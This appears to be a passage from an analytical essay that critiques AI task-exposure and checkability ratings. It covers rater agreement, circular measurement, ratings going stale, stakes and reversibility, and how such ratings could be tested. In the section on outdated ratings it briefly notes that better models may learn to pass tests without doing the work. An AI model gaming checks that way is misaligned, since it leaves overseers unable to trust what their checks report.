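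Averaging has the same weakness here as adding does in the six-part rating. A task that scores 1 on verification and 10 on everything else averages 71/8 = 8.9, which becomes 87.5 on the index. Data entry, the highest-scoring occupation, averages 76 on the index. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by saying that a task that is perfectly verifiable but impossible to simulate is no easier to train on than the reverse. That argument supports taking the lowest score at least as well as averaging. Their AI rater also predicts a "binding constraint" for each task, but they use it only to detect inconsistent reasoning.

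The choice matters less in practice than in this extreme case, because seven of the eight scores tend to rise and fall together. A single factor explains 69% of their variation. But the model gave all eight scores in one answer, so each score may partly reflect an overall assessment of the task.

Two other AI models gave similar ratings. Task scores from any two of the three models correlated at 0.87 to 0.90, although one model's scores for non-physical tasks averaged 60 and the others' averaged 52. The correlations are probably inflated, because each model scored about 43% of the tasks at zero and the models mostly agreed on which tasks needed a body. Tasks that need a body can raise a correlation considerably. This index and an older index of exposure to AI correlate at 0.91 across all tasks but at only 0.38 across those that don't need a body.

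In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two AI models from the same developer sort 18,796 tasks into four levels, from no useful role for an AI agent to full delegation. The models' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. When the models disagreed, the researchers used the lower level. By these ratings, 35.2% of the world's working time goes to tasks people could delegate at least partly, and 2.5% to tasks they could delegate fully. Using only the model that generally gave higher ratings would have raised the first figure to 51.4%.

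A group of people led by one of the researchers also rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers, and their ratings agreed with the models' at 0.85. But nobody recorded who rated which task, so the study can't show how much people agree with one another. The disagreements between people and models were mostly about checking. The people put 50 tasks at full delegation, and the models put 42 of those one level lower, where a person must still do an essential step or review the work. Raters may find it easier to agree on what AI can do than on whether someone has to check its work.

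The ratings also depended on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions described the stricter model as an agent with tools, the share of 1,500 tasks that it rated at least partly delegable rose from 37.6% to 56.8%.

Human experts agreed with each other less than the models did. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how well AI could automate tasks and how much human involvement the tasks would need. Agreement on the two ratings was 0.54 and 0.51 on a similar scale, even though the researchers arranged extra reviews to bring ratings of the same task close together. High agreement between models may show only that they learned from similar text.

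Ratings also vary between models. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same tasks and the most widely used instructions for rating exposure to AI. Agreement was as low as 57%, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. A county-level estimate based on the scores changed from significantly negative to insignificantly positive, depending on which model rated the tasks. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the researchers recommend that any study using such scores report results from several models. They call using a technology to measure itself "circular".

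### The rating may need the study it was meant to replace

A different kind of circularity is a more serious problem for the six-part rating. An organisation can use its own records to find the delay, the number of cases and the share of outcomes seen. It can estimate the check's error rate by having someone recheck a sample more carefully, and the match by comparing test cases with real ones. But to measure the gain over the base rate, it needs scored predictions, which it hoped to avoid collecting. Kahneman and Klein put the wait at about 15 years for Tetlock's study of political forecasts.

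Small gains take the longest to establish. Under the same requirements as the adviser's test, distinguishing a 5% gain from no gain takes about 120 scored cases. The bank collects that many in a few days, though it would need more because defaults are rare. The laboratory, with 12 cases a year, would need ten years to make that many decisions and another four to get the last results.

One reply is that the missing gain doesn't always matter. The thirty-year policy gets 1 point from the other five measurements, so its total would be between 1 and 5 whatever its gain, and its delay alone makes it a poor place to start. But the hiring choice could total anywhere from 7 to 11 and the research direction from 5 to 9, so the missing gains could put either one ahead.

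Another response is to use the gain from a similar decision that researchers have already studied. This is risky because experts can forecast nuclear weapons programmes much better than border changes, even over the same time horizon.

The objection is partly right, because anyone with enough scored cases to measure the gain could use them to test the AI model directly, which is better evidence than any rating. The rating is therefore most useful earlier, when an organisation is choosing which decisions to run a trial on and which records to start keeping.

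### Ratings go out of date

The gain depends on the best predictor available, and predictors are improving quickly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output, estimates that the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate doubles about every 2.7 months. If that pace held for a year, the length would grow about 20-fold, and a year-old rating could badly underestimate what AI can do.

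Some of the measurements go out of date much more slowly. Better AI can't make a two-year loan end sooner or reveal what happened to rejected applicants. The error rate of the check could move either way, because better models can write better tests but can also get better at passing tests without doing the work. An old rating is therefore more likely to underestimate the gain than the quality of the check, which it may even overestimate. To deal with this, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño give their index a date and a version number, so that new editions don't silently replace old ones. An organisation should also redo the match whenever the developer changes the model.

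### Learnable and checkable decisions

A single total can hide the difference between a decision that someone could learn to make and one that others can check, so the share-picking model could score higher than a skilled fire commander. Reporting the gain separately from the other five measurements, which mostly concern feedback, would fix this.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates them in a similar way. Its cost of automating a task depends on how hard the task is for the AI available, while its cost of verifying the result is

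wage × feedback delay / expertise available for checking

If the cost of verifying a decision is assumed to rise in proportion to the delay, a decision with a five-year delay costs 60 times as much to verify as one with a one-month delay, at the same wage and expertise. This simplification is useful, but it counts waiting as paid work, and the bank doesn't pay anyone to watch a loan for two years. A delay usually does more harm through the mistakes an organisation makes before it discovers the first one.

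In the model from *The Novelty Bottleneck*, people still have to specify whatever is new about a task, even if a computer can check the result perfectly. For example, someone can know that a product plan is wrong without knowing what the right plan would be.

### Stakes and reversibility

The six measurements also leave out how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. A patch that changes a website's colours and one that changes an insulin pump's dose could both score 19.

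Adding harm as a seventh measurement would be a mistake if people then summed the scores, because high scores for quick and frequent checks could offset the risk of a death. It is better to use the rating to estimate how soon someone would discover an error, and to consider separately what would happen in the meantime. At 20,000 approvals a year, the bank will have approved about 40,000 loans by the time it learns how the first ones ended. If the AI model has a systematic fault, it may affect all of them. The bank could limit the damage by letting the model decide only a small fraction of the loans for the first two years.

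Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. An agent could have standing permission to do routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. In areas such as health care, it would get access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. If an important, irreversible task goes wrong, the system should stop or call a person instead of automatically reassigning it to another agent.

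For important decisions that rate near zero, such as the thirty-year policy, Kahneman and Klein's paper suggests the premortem, a modest tool that doesn't need outcomes. A team that has agreed on a plan imagines that the plan has failed disastrously, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. People tend to think of more criticisms when they take an outcome as certain, and the exercise makes it easier to disagree. A team could ask an AI model to do the same, but it would still take thirty years to check the model's list against the policy's results.

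### How to test the rating

A proper test would have three steps:

1. Several people rate the same hundred types of decision independently, without knowing how well AI does on them, and researchers measure how far they agree.
2. Organisations give the same AI model some decisions of each type. Experts then examine a random sample of its decisions much more thoroughly than the ordinary check does.
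3. Researchers find out whether the types with higher ratings had fewer errors that the ordinary check missed. They also compare the sum, the lowest score and the time to a verdict with simpler guides, such as the delay alone.

The second step is the difficult one because experts can examine code patches and sepsis alerts in depth but can't determine how a thirty-year policy will turn out. The test could therefore cover only decisions that are at least moderately checkable. The evidence for the verifier's law is also limited to such decisions.

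The published schemes have passed easier tests. The ratings by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño correlate with use of Anthropic's model Claude at 0.69 across occupations and 0.86 across 101 countries. But usage measures what people bring to AI, not how well it does the work, and the models that did the rating came from the same developer as the usage data.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scores 19,265 tasks by how much they consist of carrying out work rather than judging it, and compares the scores with employment. Between 2022 and 2025, occupations with more execution shrank faster in sectors where a larger share of firms had used AI in 2017. The pattern disappeared when the measure of AI use accounted for how many employees each firm had, and the data couldn't separate AI from other software. Older human ratings of activities such as inspecting and coaching predicted employment growth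 more strongly than the new score did.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave a comparison with actual automation to later work. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* argues that nobody can know whether exposure scores are correct until researchers can compare them with evidence. Even jobs data would test a checkability rating only indirectly, because an employer can replace people with AI and never find out how many of the AI's decisions were wrong.
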